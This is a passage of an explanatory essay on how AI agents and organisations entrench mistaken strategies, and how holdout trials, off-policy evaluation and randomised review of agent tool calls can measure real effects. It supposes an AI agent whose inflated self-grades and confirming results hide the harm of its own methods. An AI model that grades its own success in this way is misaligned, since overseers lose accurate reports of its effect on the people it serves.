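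An agent that decides more slowly is less likely to abandon a good method. If it phoned for ten tenants and gave up only when fewer than half recovered, it would drop the good method 4.7% of the time instead of 21.6%. Denrell and March find that slow, imprecise or forgetful learners take more chances on new options but also stay longer with poor ones. In this example, the agent would use a bad method for ten tenants instead of three before dropping it.

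### A harmful strategy that succeeds six times in ten

Now suppose the agent sends every landlord a stern letter, which reduces the share of tenants who clear their arrears from 65% to 60%. The agent keeps any method that works more than half the time. The letter has a 76% chance of passing this test after 20 tenants and a better than 99% chance after 200, so the agent becomes more confident in the letter as it handles more cases. For every 1,000 tenants, the letter leaves 50 more in arrears than there would have been without it.

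Inflated self-grades would make the problem worse, but the agent can keep using a poor strategy without them. It has an accurate estimate of the success rate with the letter but doesn't know that the rate without it is 65%.

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe the same problem in companies and public bodies. They call it superstitious learning when people feel strongly that they are learning from experience but are wrong about how their actions are connected to the outcomes. It often happens when success depends little on what anyone does. In very good times almost every routine works, so an organisation commits to whatever it tried first. It keeps changing routines in very bad times, because none of them work.

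The three-tenant test shows how badly this can go:

| Conditions | Recovery without the method | Recovery with it | Chance that the agent keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times, harmful method | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Bad times, helpful method | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Raising the target as results improve doesn't solve the problem. Levitt and March point out that when a target adjusts quickly to recent performance, whether results land above or below it is almost a matter of chance.

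Practice can also entrench an inferior method, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. After 200 letters, the agent has good templates and knows which office to write to, while its first phone calls are clumsy. The letters may then get better results, even if phoning would work better with equal practice. The trap is less stable when the alternative is much better or the learner improves at it quickly.

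Some field evidence points to superstitious learning in people. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examines mergers between American banks and finds that the more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one performed. The pattern grew stronger with experience, but was weaker where past deals had been more varied and where managers had systematically written down what they knew. These are correlations, so other differences between the banks may explain part of them.

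### Beliefs that fit everything the agent sees

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced a concept from game theory that explains how wrong beliefs can survive because nothing tests them. In a self-confirming equilibrium, all players do what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens but can be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, the agent may never ask for a payment holiday because it expects landlords to refuse, while landlords never offer one because they expect tenants to stop paying altogether. Both could be mistaken and never see evidence of it.

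Whether an agent runs the test depends on how far ahead it looks. The lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* note that impatient or short-sighted players experiment little. Suppose the agent's usual method works 60% of the time. It thinks there is a 25% chance that phoning works 80% of the time and a 75% chance that it works only 40% of the time, for an average of 50%. For a single tenant, the usual method is the better choice. With 100 tenants, phoning the first ten would lose one recovery on average. If those ten calls were enough to reveal the truth, the agent would have a 25% chance of raising its success rate by 20 percentage points for the other 90, an average gain of 4.5 recoveries. An agent that treats each case separately ignores this later gain, so it never phones.

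Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, apply this idea to beliefs about cause and effect. They call a belief and an action a steady state when the action is the best one given the belief and its results give no reason to change the belief. In their example, a tribe prays before every dawn because it is certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. Each sunrise fits the belief. One missed prayer would refute it, but the tribe keeps praying because it expects disaster if it stops.

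The paper's other example is a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Locals breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the snake population grows. In the paper's model, the governor expects the bounty to raise his payoff from −2 to −1 but gets −5, so he abandons both the belief and the bounty. His belief was as wrong as the tribe's, but acting on it produced results that contradicted it.

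The stern letter is like the prayer. Suppose the agent believes that the letter raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60%, when the letter really lowers it from 65% to 60%. Both the false belief and the truth predict 60% with the letter, so the agent can't tell which is right by sending more letters. It could find out by leaving some tenants without a letter, but it would learn more slowly than by skipping a prayer. If one of those tenants recovers, the odds in favour of the truth rise by a factor of only 0.65/0.40, or about 1.6.

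Someone with a wrong assumption doesn't always settle on one belief. Halpern and colleagues describe a person who is sure that one of two actions works 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. Both actually work 50% of the time. Whichever action the person uses, they see it work about half the time and come to believe that the other is the better one, so they switch back and forth forever. More data can't help, because the person never considers that both actions might work 50% of the time.

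Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its beliefs are incomplete and places some value on surprise. Such an agent has a reason to try unfamiliar actions, but mainly when the familiar ones look poor. A 60% success rate may therefore be high enough to keep the tenant agent from trying unfamiliar actions.

### When a model treats its own choice as a clue

Besides lacking evidence, an agent can wrongly treat its own choice as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts the next word. Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows which box it is always opens that one. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box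 itself, it picks at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. The paper calls this self-delusion.

The error comes from a confounder. The expert's choice showed where the prize was because the expert knew, but the model doesn't know, so its own choice is not evidence of the location. An agent trained on experienced caseworkers' files could make the same mistake. If the caseworkers proposed repayment plans mostly to landlords they knew to be flexible, the agent might propose a plan to a landlord it knows nothing about and then treat its own proposal as evidence that the landlord is flexible.

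In a longer example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert should update its belief that machine θ is the best according to

new belief ∝ old belief × P(result | θ, choice).

If it treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies by P(choice | θ), which is 0.6 for the machine it chose and 0.1 for any other. The table shows what each round then does to the odds that the chosen machine, and not some particular other one, is the best:

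| Result | Correct change in the odds | Change under self-delusion |
|---|---|---|
| The machine pays | × 3 | × 18 |
| The machine doesn't pay | × 1/3 | × 2 |

Under self-delusion, even a failure makes the model more confident in the machine it chose. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds in which a model makes this mistake. In two of these runs, the model settles on a wrong machine, and in one run it picks the same wrong machine 19 times. In three runs with the correct update, the model ends up choosing the best machine most of the time.

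The correction requires knowing which entries in a record are the model's own actions and what the expert knew that the model doesn't. During training, an expert can supply the correction by stating what they would have done at each point of the model's own attempt. Old records alone aren't enough, and Ortega and colleagues leave that case open. The delusion matters little when observations soon reveal the hidden fact, for instance when the landlord replies. The paper establishes the effect in mathematics and small simulations, but companies also train today's agents in other ways, so it is uncertain how much the effect matters for them.

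### Whether language models try the alternatives

Exploration, which means trying options that don't currently look best, breaks the hot stove effect and many self-confirming beliefs. A standard method, the upper confidence bound or UCB, picks the option with the highest value of

average result + C × √(ln t / N),

where t is the number of cases so far, N is how many of them used this option, and C sets how strongly to explore. Suppose phoning has worked in 1 of 3 cases and letters in 10 of 17. With C = 0.5, phoning scores 0.33 + 0.50 = 0.83 and letters score 0.59 + 0.21 = 0.80, so the agent phones again despite the worse record. But UCB chooses only among the options on its list. If sending nothing isn't one of them, the stern letter is safe.

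Language models on their own explore much less than this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model delegate 50 sums, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models saw an accurate running record, yet across 30 runs they tended to choose the same helper almost every time, often the worse one. Always choosing the worse helper gives only about five fewer correct answers out of 50, and such a small gap is hard to detect, but UCB chose the better helper clearly more often on the same task.

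Telling a model to explore has had mixed results. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, a 2025 study of simple choice games, models often committed early to worse options unless the prompt asked them to explore, and even then they struggled when the options were close. Choi and colleagues tested such prompts in a harder setting, where models chose among helpers whose answers changed over time. The prompts often did worse than choosing helpers at random, while an explicit rule with a UCB-style bonus did better. According to Wang and colleagues, making a model's output more random is a poor substitute. Their models stuck rigidly to one of two equally good options, and the extra randomness mainly changed how the behaviour looked without changing the underlying strategy.

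Training can raise average results and still leave this weakness, so a developer who looks only at average scores can miss the runs that go badly wrong. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on games of this kind until they performed about as well as UCB. The trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to give up on the best option early and never return to it. Some models trained to imitate UCB beat it on average by exploring less.

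Designers can instead build exploration into an agent. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues have their agent try each way of using its memory in turn, then choose one at random 10% of the time, so that it never permanently abandons any of them. This does little harm on a benchmark, but when an agent is helping tenants, each random choice gives somebody help that the agent expects to be worse.

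When the options are people, too little exploration can also be unfair. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models allocate tasks among members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models came to favour particular groups for particular tasks, and their allocations were less fair than those of human participants. Newer and larger models were even less fair. An early success by one group is enough to start this bias, because the model is then less likely to test the other groups.

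### Signs of the trap in working systems

The evidence that deployed AI systems confirm their own mistakes is mostly theoretical. Nobody seems to have documented a working agent that kept a harmful strategy because its results appeared to confirm it. The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring, because such an agent's logs would contain a steady run of successes, which would make the problem hard to notice.

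Medicine offers the most developed warnings, though as hypothetical cases. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to treat fewer. It uses a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only those patients. The model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours a poor outlook, but these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. With invented survival rates and two groups of equal size, the result could look like this:

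| Policy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Survival overall | Model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40% | 70% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Treat only those with a good outlook | 25% | 70% | 47.5% | 0.73 |

A model that predicts patients' outcomes can rank patients more accurately after its use has harmed them, because withholding treatment from those with a poor outlook makes the poor outcome more likely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a hospital moves from treating everyone to treating only patients with a good outlook, if the treatment benefits both those patients and the ones with a poor outlook.

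Retraining can deepen the error. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that gives certain transplant patients with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The transplant patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. Because these patients don't receive ECMO, any improvement in it would go unnoticed. Conversely, a useful model can seem to be getting worse. If doctors respond to its warning of septic shock and prevent the shock, the warning looks like a false alarm.

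Acting on a prediction can prevent us from learning whether it was right, even when acting on it doesn't change the outcome. For this reason, *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling even in cases where the patient would have died anyway.

Outside data can break the loop. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. The tenant agent could likewise study tenants whose caseworkers ignored its advice. But doctors and caseworkers usually have reasons for overriding a system, such as a patient who looks stronger than the chart suggests, so these cases may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. Choosing a holdout group at random avoids that problem.

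## Measuring what would have happened without the agent

A holdout group is a randomly chosen group of people on whom the agent does not act. The tenant agent could create one by contacting a random 80% of new tenants and leaving the other 20% alone. The holdout group shows how tenants do on average without contact.

### Why a random draw removes selection bias

Selection bias arises when helped and unhelped people would have differed even without the help. Choosing whom to help at random removes this bias on average, because the choice is unrelated to a tenant's job, savings or relatives, or to confounders that nobody has thought of. Without help, both groups would recover at the same rate on average, so the difference between their actual recovery rates estimates the average effect of the help.

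The groups can still differ by chance. Suppose 560 of 800 contacted tenants clear their arrears (70%), and 130 of the 200 in the holdout group do (65%). The estimated effect is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Splitting the 1,000 tenants evenly would reduce the margin to about 6 points, but 300 more tenants would go without help.

The analysis also has to keep people in the groups the draw put them in, a rule researchers call intention to treat. If 100 of the 800 tenants never open the agent's message, they still count as contacted. Dropping them would leave the better-organised tenants in one group and every kind of tenant in the other, which would bring back selection bias. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering help, including to people who ignore the offer.

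### People, groups or single decisions

Randomising person by person is simplest, but it fails when people affect one another, for instance by competing for the same relief fund. The agent could instead randomise whole towns, each with its own fund, and compare towns where it works with towns where it doesn't.

Group randomisation needs more people, because tenants in one town share a job market and tend to recover or struggle together. A common approximation multiplies the required sample by

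1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between groups. With 20 tenants per town and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Telling a 70% recovery rate from 65% would then take about 2,670 tenants on each side instead of 1,370.

An agent that makes many decisions about the same person can randomise each decision. Whenever the tenant agent proposes a reminder, a coin toss could determine whether it goes out. This measures the effect of one more reminder at that point, but not the effect of having the agent all year, because every tenant gets some reminders.

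### What to measure, when and by whom

The main outcome should be what the help is meant to achieve, such as cleared arrears, and researchers should name it before they see any results. Someone who tests a useless programme on 20 measures will find, on average, one statistically significant effect by chance at the usual 5% level.

The length of the follow-up can change the estimated effect. In the lotteries for emergency rental assistance, the winners' early lead had almost disappeared after ten months, which a one-month study would have missed.

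The agent shouldn't assess the outcome itself. Its self-grades are biased, and they exist only for tenants it helped, so the holdout group has none. A landlord's rent ledger covers both groups. If the outcome requires judgement, the person judging it should not know which tenants the agent helped. Follow-up questions should reach both groups by the same route, since tenants who already talk to the agent are more likely to answer its questions.

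### Whether it is fair to withhold help

A holdout group leaves some people without help that might have kept them in their homes. This is a strong objection when good evidence already shows that the help works. Before such evidence exists, the untested programme may be the greater risk. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, boys who received counselling did no better than those who didn't, and possibly worse.

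Several designs reduce the harm of withholding help from a holdout group. If the agent can serve only 800 of 1,000 tenants, 200 will miss out anyway, and choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as first come, first served. A waitlist gives the holdout group the same help later, although it rules out long-term comparisons. The holdout group can also keep all its usual services, or get everything except the feature being tested. A tenant with an eviction hearing tomorrow should get help outside the trial.

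When people already use an AI system, researchers can ask some of them to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. The one-day group served as the comparison. Because both groups had agreed to go without AI, they were less likely to drop out at different rates or answer according to what they thought the study expected.

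Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16, though only 442 people answered that survey. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or working time. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some wrote that they had asked friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the AI. Participants knew which group they were in. All had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

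### Reusing records with inverse propensity scoring

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one way of acting to estimate how another would perform. Its simplest form, inverse propensity scoring, requires each action's propensity, which is the probability with which the agent took it.

Let pᵢ be the probability that tenant i gets contacted, Aᵢ = 1 if the agent made contact and 0 if not, and Yᵢ = 1 if the tenant recovered. The estimated recovery rate under "always contact" is

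(1/n) Σ AᵢYᵢ / pᵢ.

The agent contacts tenant i with probability pᵢ. If it does, the tenant adds Yᵢ(1)/pᵢ to the sum, and otherwise the tenant adds 0. The expected contribution is pᵢ × Yᵢ(1)/pᵢ = Yᵢ(1), the tenant's outcome with contact, so the average over all tenants is correct in expectation even though the agent contacted only some of them. The estimate for "never contact" uses 1 − Aᵢ in place of Aᵢ and 1 − pᵢ in place of pᵢ.

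In the example of 1,000 tenants, each had a 0.8 chance of contact:

- "Always contact" scores (560/0.8)/1,000 = 70%.
- "Never contact" scores (130/0.2)/1,000 = 65%.

These are just the two groups' success rates, because every tenant had the same chance. The method becomes useful when the chances differ. Suppose the agent contacts 90% of tenants with steady wages, for whom contact makes no difference, and 40% of tenants without work, whom it helps:

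| Tenants | Contacted | Recovered | Not contacted | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with steady wages | 450 | 360 | 50 | 40 |
| 500 without work | 200 | 90 | 300 | 90 |

The raw success rates are 69% with contact and 37% without, a gap of 32 percentage points. Inverse propensity scoring gives (360/0.9 + 90/0.4)/1,000 = 62.5% for "always contact" and (40/0.1 + 90/0.6)/1,000 = 55% for "never contact", so the effect is 7.5 percentage points. Most of the raw gap came from contacting people who were likely to recover anyway.

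The same records can be used to evaluate a policy that nobody has used. Contacting only tenants without work would give (40/0.1 + 90/0.4)/1,000 = 62.5%, the same result as contacting everybody.

### Adding a prediction

The doubly robust estimator starts from a prediction mᵢ of how each tenant would do with contact and uses the records to correct it:

(1/n) Σ [ mᵢ + Aᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ ].

In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 tenants had a 0.8 chance of contact. If a model predicts a 60% recovery rate for everyone, it predicts 480 recoveries among the 800 contacted tenants, 80 fewer than the actual 560. The correction is (80/0.8)/1,000 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 60% to the correct 70%.

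The method is called doubly robust because it is reliable as long as either the propensities or the predictions are correct. If someone records the propensity as 0.5 by mistake but the prediction is right at 70%, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 70%. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 60% and a propensity of 0.5, the estimate is 60% + (80/0.5)/1,000 = 76%.

When the agent's developer knows the propensities, the main benefit of a prediction is lower variance. Dividing by a small probability gives a few people enormous weight. If the agent leaves only 2% of tenants alone, each of them stands in for 50, and a single extra recovery raises the "never contact" score by 5 points. The table shows the margin of error for that score with 1,000 tenants and a true rate of 65%:

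| Share of tenants left alone | Inverse propensity scoring | Doubly robust, with a prediction of 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±10 points | ±7 points |
| 2% | ±35 points | ±21 points |

Records that match a particular plan become rarer as the number of decisions grows. If a coin toss settles each of ten decisions, on average only one record in 1,024 will match the whole plan.

Both methods fail if the agent never tried an action, just as an agent that helps everyone can't calculate ΔP. Its prediction for uncontacted tenants would then be a guess that it couldn't correct from any record. Both methods therefore require what statisticians call positivity, meaning that every action being evaluated must have had some chance of happening.

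Unrecorded probabilities cause a less obvious failure. Someone who assumed a propensity of 0.5 in the example would calculate a recovery rate of 112% for "always contact" and 26% for "never contact". The first figure is impossible, but smaller mistakes produce believable numbers. When a language model itself decides whom to contact, there is usually no record of the probability. Researchers can estimate one from the records about each tenant, but any unrecorded information that influenced the model's decision can still be a confounder. It is safer to make the draw with a random-number generator outside the model and log the probability with each decision.

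### Randomising review inside an agent's task

A developer may want to know which of an agent's steps are worth checking. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated online shop, where the agent looks up and changes orders for customers played by another model. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, a coin toss determined whether the call went straight through or to a reviewer, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. The benchmark's checks then determined whether the whole task succeeded.

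The researchers ran two agents 2,280 times each. They used a doubly robust estimator to work out how reviewing one call changed the chance of success, while coin tosses continued to decide later reviews:

| Agent | Type of call | Estimated effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | All calls that look something up | Positive |
| GPT-5 nano | Identifying the customer, reading order details | Positive |
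| GPT-5 nano | Browsing the catalogue | Unclear |
| GPT-5 nano | All calls that change a record | Positive |
| GPT-5 nano | Cancelling an order, changing its items | Positive |
| GPT-5 nano | Changing the payment | Unclear |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | All calls that look something up | Close to zero |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Reading account details | Positive |

For Claude Haiku 5.5, a developer who looked only at the average for all look-ups might have dropped reviews that were worth keeping.

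A second test used a simulated phone and gave partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (range −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one tool in that group, which turns a date into a timestamp, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Two or three groups would probably seem to matter even if review did nothing, so the researchers recommend a separate trial of any tool that looks promising.

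Sawarni and colleagues also used the shop records to estimate what would happen under a policy where a reviewer checked every call of one type and no others. This is harder than estimating the effect of a single review, because each review changes what the agent does next and few recorded runs happen to follow such a policy. They had to assume a particular form for the effects. They then tested nine of these policies for GPT-5 nano with 456 new runs each. The old records and the new runs both gave positive estimates for all nine policies, and eight of the new results fell within the range calculated from the records.

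This is good evidence that off-policy evaluation can work for agents, at least with small models and simulated customers. The comparison is between an agent with review and the same agent without review, so it can't show whether customers would have managed just as well without an agent.

### Advice that people followed

Trials with people have compared AI help with quite different alternatives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants discussed their health, career or relationships in eight of the nine randomly assigned versions, and hobbies and interests in the control version.

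Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had also picked up some suggestions. The advice influenced what people did, but the first group's well-being was slightly lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation and no different at the follow-up.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies, where the difference was if anything larger. People who are ready to change something may be both more likely to act on a suggestion and more likely to feel better. The researchers could not rule this out, because they randomised the conversation but not whether people followed the advice. An agent that looked only at people who took its advice would count their improvement as a success, even though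 the advice may not have caused it.

Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. It also covered only one short conversation, used a filter that blocked harmful advice, and relied on people's own reports. Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly improved later well-being compared with impersonal advice, but still not compared with talking about hobbies.

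*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) likewise compared only versions of AI advice, with 992 people over five days. Several changes, including how useful and close the AI seemed, came mostly from repeated conversations rather than personalisation. The study had no group that went without conversations, so its evidence about the effect of repetition comes from comparing the same people before and after.

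### A chatbot that knew the answer

An AI system can perform well alone without helping the person who uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

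| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Compared with the chatbot users, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and did about as well at choosing what to do. Doctors had set the correct answers in advance, so neither the models nor the participants graded themselves.

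In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their answer. When simulated users replaced the participants, the results were better but only weakly matched the real ones. This is a reason for caution about trials in simulated shops too.

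The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the high scores the models got when tested alone did not reveal the problem. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, compared the need for tests with real users to the need for clinical trials of new medicines.

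### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult in two studies. The tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often work without a doctor.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. The size of the benefit depended on who assessed it:

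| Assessor | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Clinicians who had the tool | All respondents said it improved their care |
| GPT-4.1, reading the notes | 19% fewer diagnostic errors, 22% fewer treatment errors |
| Independent physicians, reading the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Patients, in follow-up calls | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% without the tool |

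The difference patients reported could be due to chance. The physicians' ratings suggest a real improvement, but the physicians judged care from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve those ratings without changing the patient's treatment. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for only some patients could apply what they learned from it to the others. The main outcome was whether experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days.

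Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those in the control group, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw figures slightly favor the control group and the adjusted figures favor AI, but neither shows a clear effect. One likely reason they differ is that the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The largest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the control group. Randomly assigning 103 clinicians is more likely to produce this kind of imbalance than randomly assigning thousands of patients.

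A benefit was also hard to detect because failures were rare. Detecting a drop from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group by the sample-size formula given earlier, before allowing for the grouping by clinician. The adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. That reduction would be worthwhile for a tool that cost four cents a visit, but the trial was too small to confirm or exclude it.

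The tool did improve the records again. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as appropriate in the AI group. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. In a sample of 1,000 serious warnings, experts considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, which limited how much the tool could change patients' outcomes.

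Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult, saying she would have missed the sign "on any other day". She may well be right, but this is her judgement about what she would have done without the tool. Her account is compatible with the trial's result, despite the apparent conflict. A few important catches among thousands of colds and infections would barely change an average, and a missed heart defect might not cause treatment to fail within 14 days.

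### An app that did better than a waitlist

The clearest benefits appeared in a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as writing a journal or complimenting a friend. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waitlist for six weeks in autumn 2024. Students on the waitlist kept their college's usual support.

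By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and resilience. Mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing fell in the control group but held steady among students with the app. The trial found no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

These gains are plausible, but the evidence for them is not strong. Many of the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, and the students rated themselves, knowing whether they had the app. Comparison with a waitlist can't separate the effect of the chatbot's advice from the effects of getting attention or expecting to improve. When Luettgau's study controlled for much of this with conversations about hobbies, the apparent benefit of personal advice disappeared. Two of the Flourish researchers also work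 for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

Most of these trials tested systems that newer ones have since replaced. The version of GPT-4o that Luettgau and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients from April to July 2025, but their paper was not accepted until June 2026. A hospital or housing charity choosing a system today will rarely find a trial of the exact model it is considering.

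Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use an old trial to calculate a range for a new model's effect. The method is for tools that make a prediction and leave the decision to a person. Researchers run the new model on the old trial's cases and compare its predictions with the old model's and with the truth. They then make two main assumptions:

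- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one.
- People trust a more accurate model more, which helps when its prediction is right and hurts when it is wrong.

Suppose a tool predicts whether a tenant qualifies for a relief grant, and a caseworker decides what to do. In an old trial, 66% of tenants recovered with the tool and 50% without it. A new version is more accurate for every kind of tenant. With invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

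| Old tool | New tool | Share of tenants | Recovered with old tool | Possible range with new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60% | 75% | 75% to 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 50% | 50% to 100% |
| Right | Wrong | 5% | 70% | 0% to 70% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15% | 50% | 0% to 50% |

Weighting each row by its share gives a recovery rate between 55% and 91% with the new tool. Ignoring sampling error, the new tool is therefore better than no tool, but it could be better or worse than the old one. The range is wide because the assumptions give only a minimum recovery rate when the new tool is right and only a maximum when it is wrong.

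Trial data can sometimes refute the assumptions. If tenants did better with a tool that was wrong about them than with one that was right, the first assumption would be false. An assumption that passes such a test might still fail for a future model. Zhang and colleagues have demonstrated the method only in a simulation based partly on real data.

The method works best when researchers can later establish the right prediction for every case, as they can with a diagnosis or eligibility for a grant. A letter to a landlord has no single right answer to check, so a small permanent holdout group is more practical for an agent that writes such letters. Each new version of the agent then has its own comparison group from its first day, although a version used for only a few weeks may still serve too few tenants for researchers to detect a 5-point effect.

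## Uplift modelling and the choice of whom to help

A trial's average effect can hide large differences between people. With invented figures, the tenant agent's overall effect, from 65% to 70%, could come from these three groups:

| Tenants | Share of all tenants | Recover without help | Recover with help | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a secure income | 40% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Between jobs | 40% | 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 points |
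| With an informal deal with the landlord | 20% | 45% | 35% | −10 points |

If the agent helps everyone, 70% of tenants clear their arrears, compared with 65% if it helps no one. If it helps only the tenants who are between jobs, 72% do, and the agent does less than half the work.

Uplift is the treatment effect for people with given characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect. An ordinary predictive model estimates only one of the two outcomes, such as a tenant's chance of recovering with help, and that can be a poor guide to whom to help. Say the agent has time for 40% of tenants. If it picks those most likely to recover with help, it picks the ones with a secure income, and the recovery rate stays at 65%. If it picks those most at risk without help, it picks everyone with an informal deal and half of those between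 jobs, and the rate is 66.5%, which is still below the 67% that a lottery would give.

### Four types of people

Marketers usually divide people into four types: those the action helps, those who would be fine anyway, those beyond help, and those it harms. Nobody can tell which type a particular person is, because each observed result fits two of them:

| | Recovered | Still behind |
|---|---|---|
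| Agent helped | Helped, or fine anyway | Beyond help, or harmed |
| Agent did not help | Fine anyway, or harmed | Helped, or beyond help |

A group's uplift, τ(x), doesn't establish whether an action helped a particular member, because the same average can come from different mixtures of help and harm. But *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) shows that the best estimate of τ(x) is also the best available guess at an individual's effect, judged by average squared error.

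### Origins in marketing

Uplift modelling began with companies deciding whom to send advertisements. Radcliffe and Surry (2011) write in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* that their interest began around 1996, and they published an outline of their method in 1999. Companies at the time relied on "response models", which predict who will buy after receiving a mailing. A company using these models credits the mailing with purchases by customers who had already decided to buy. If the mailing contains a discount coupon, such a customer will probably use it, so the company loses money on a sale that it attributes to the coupon.

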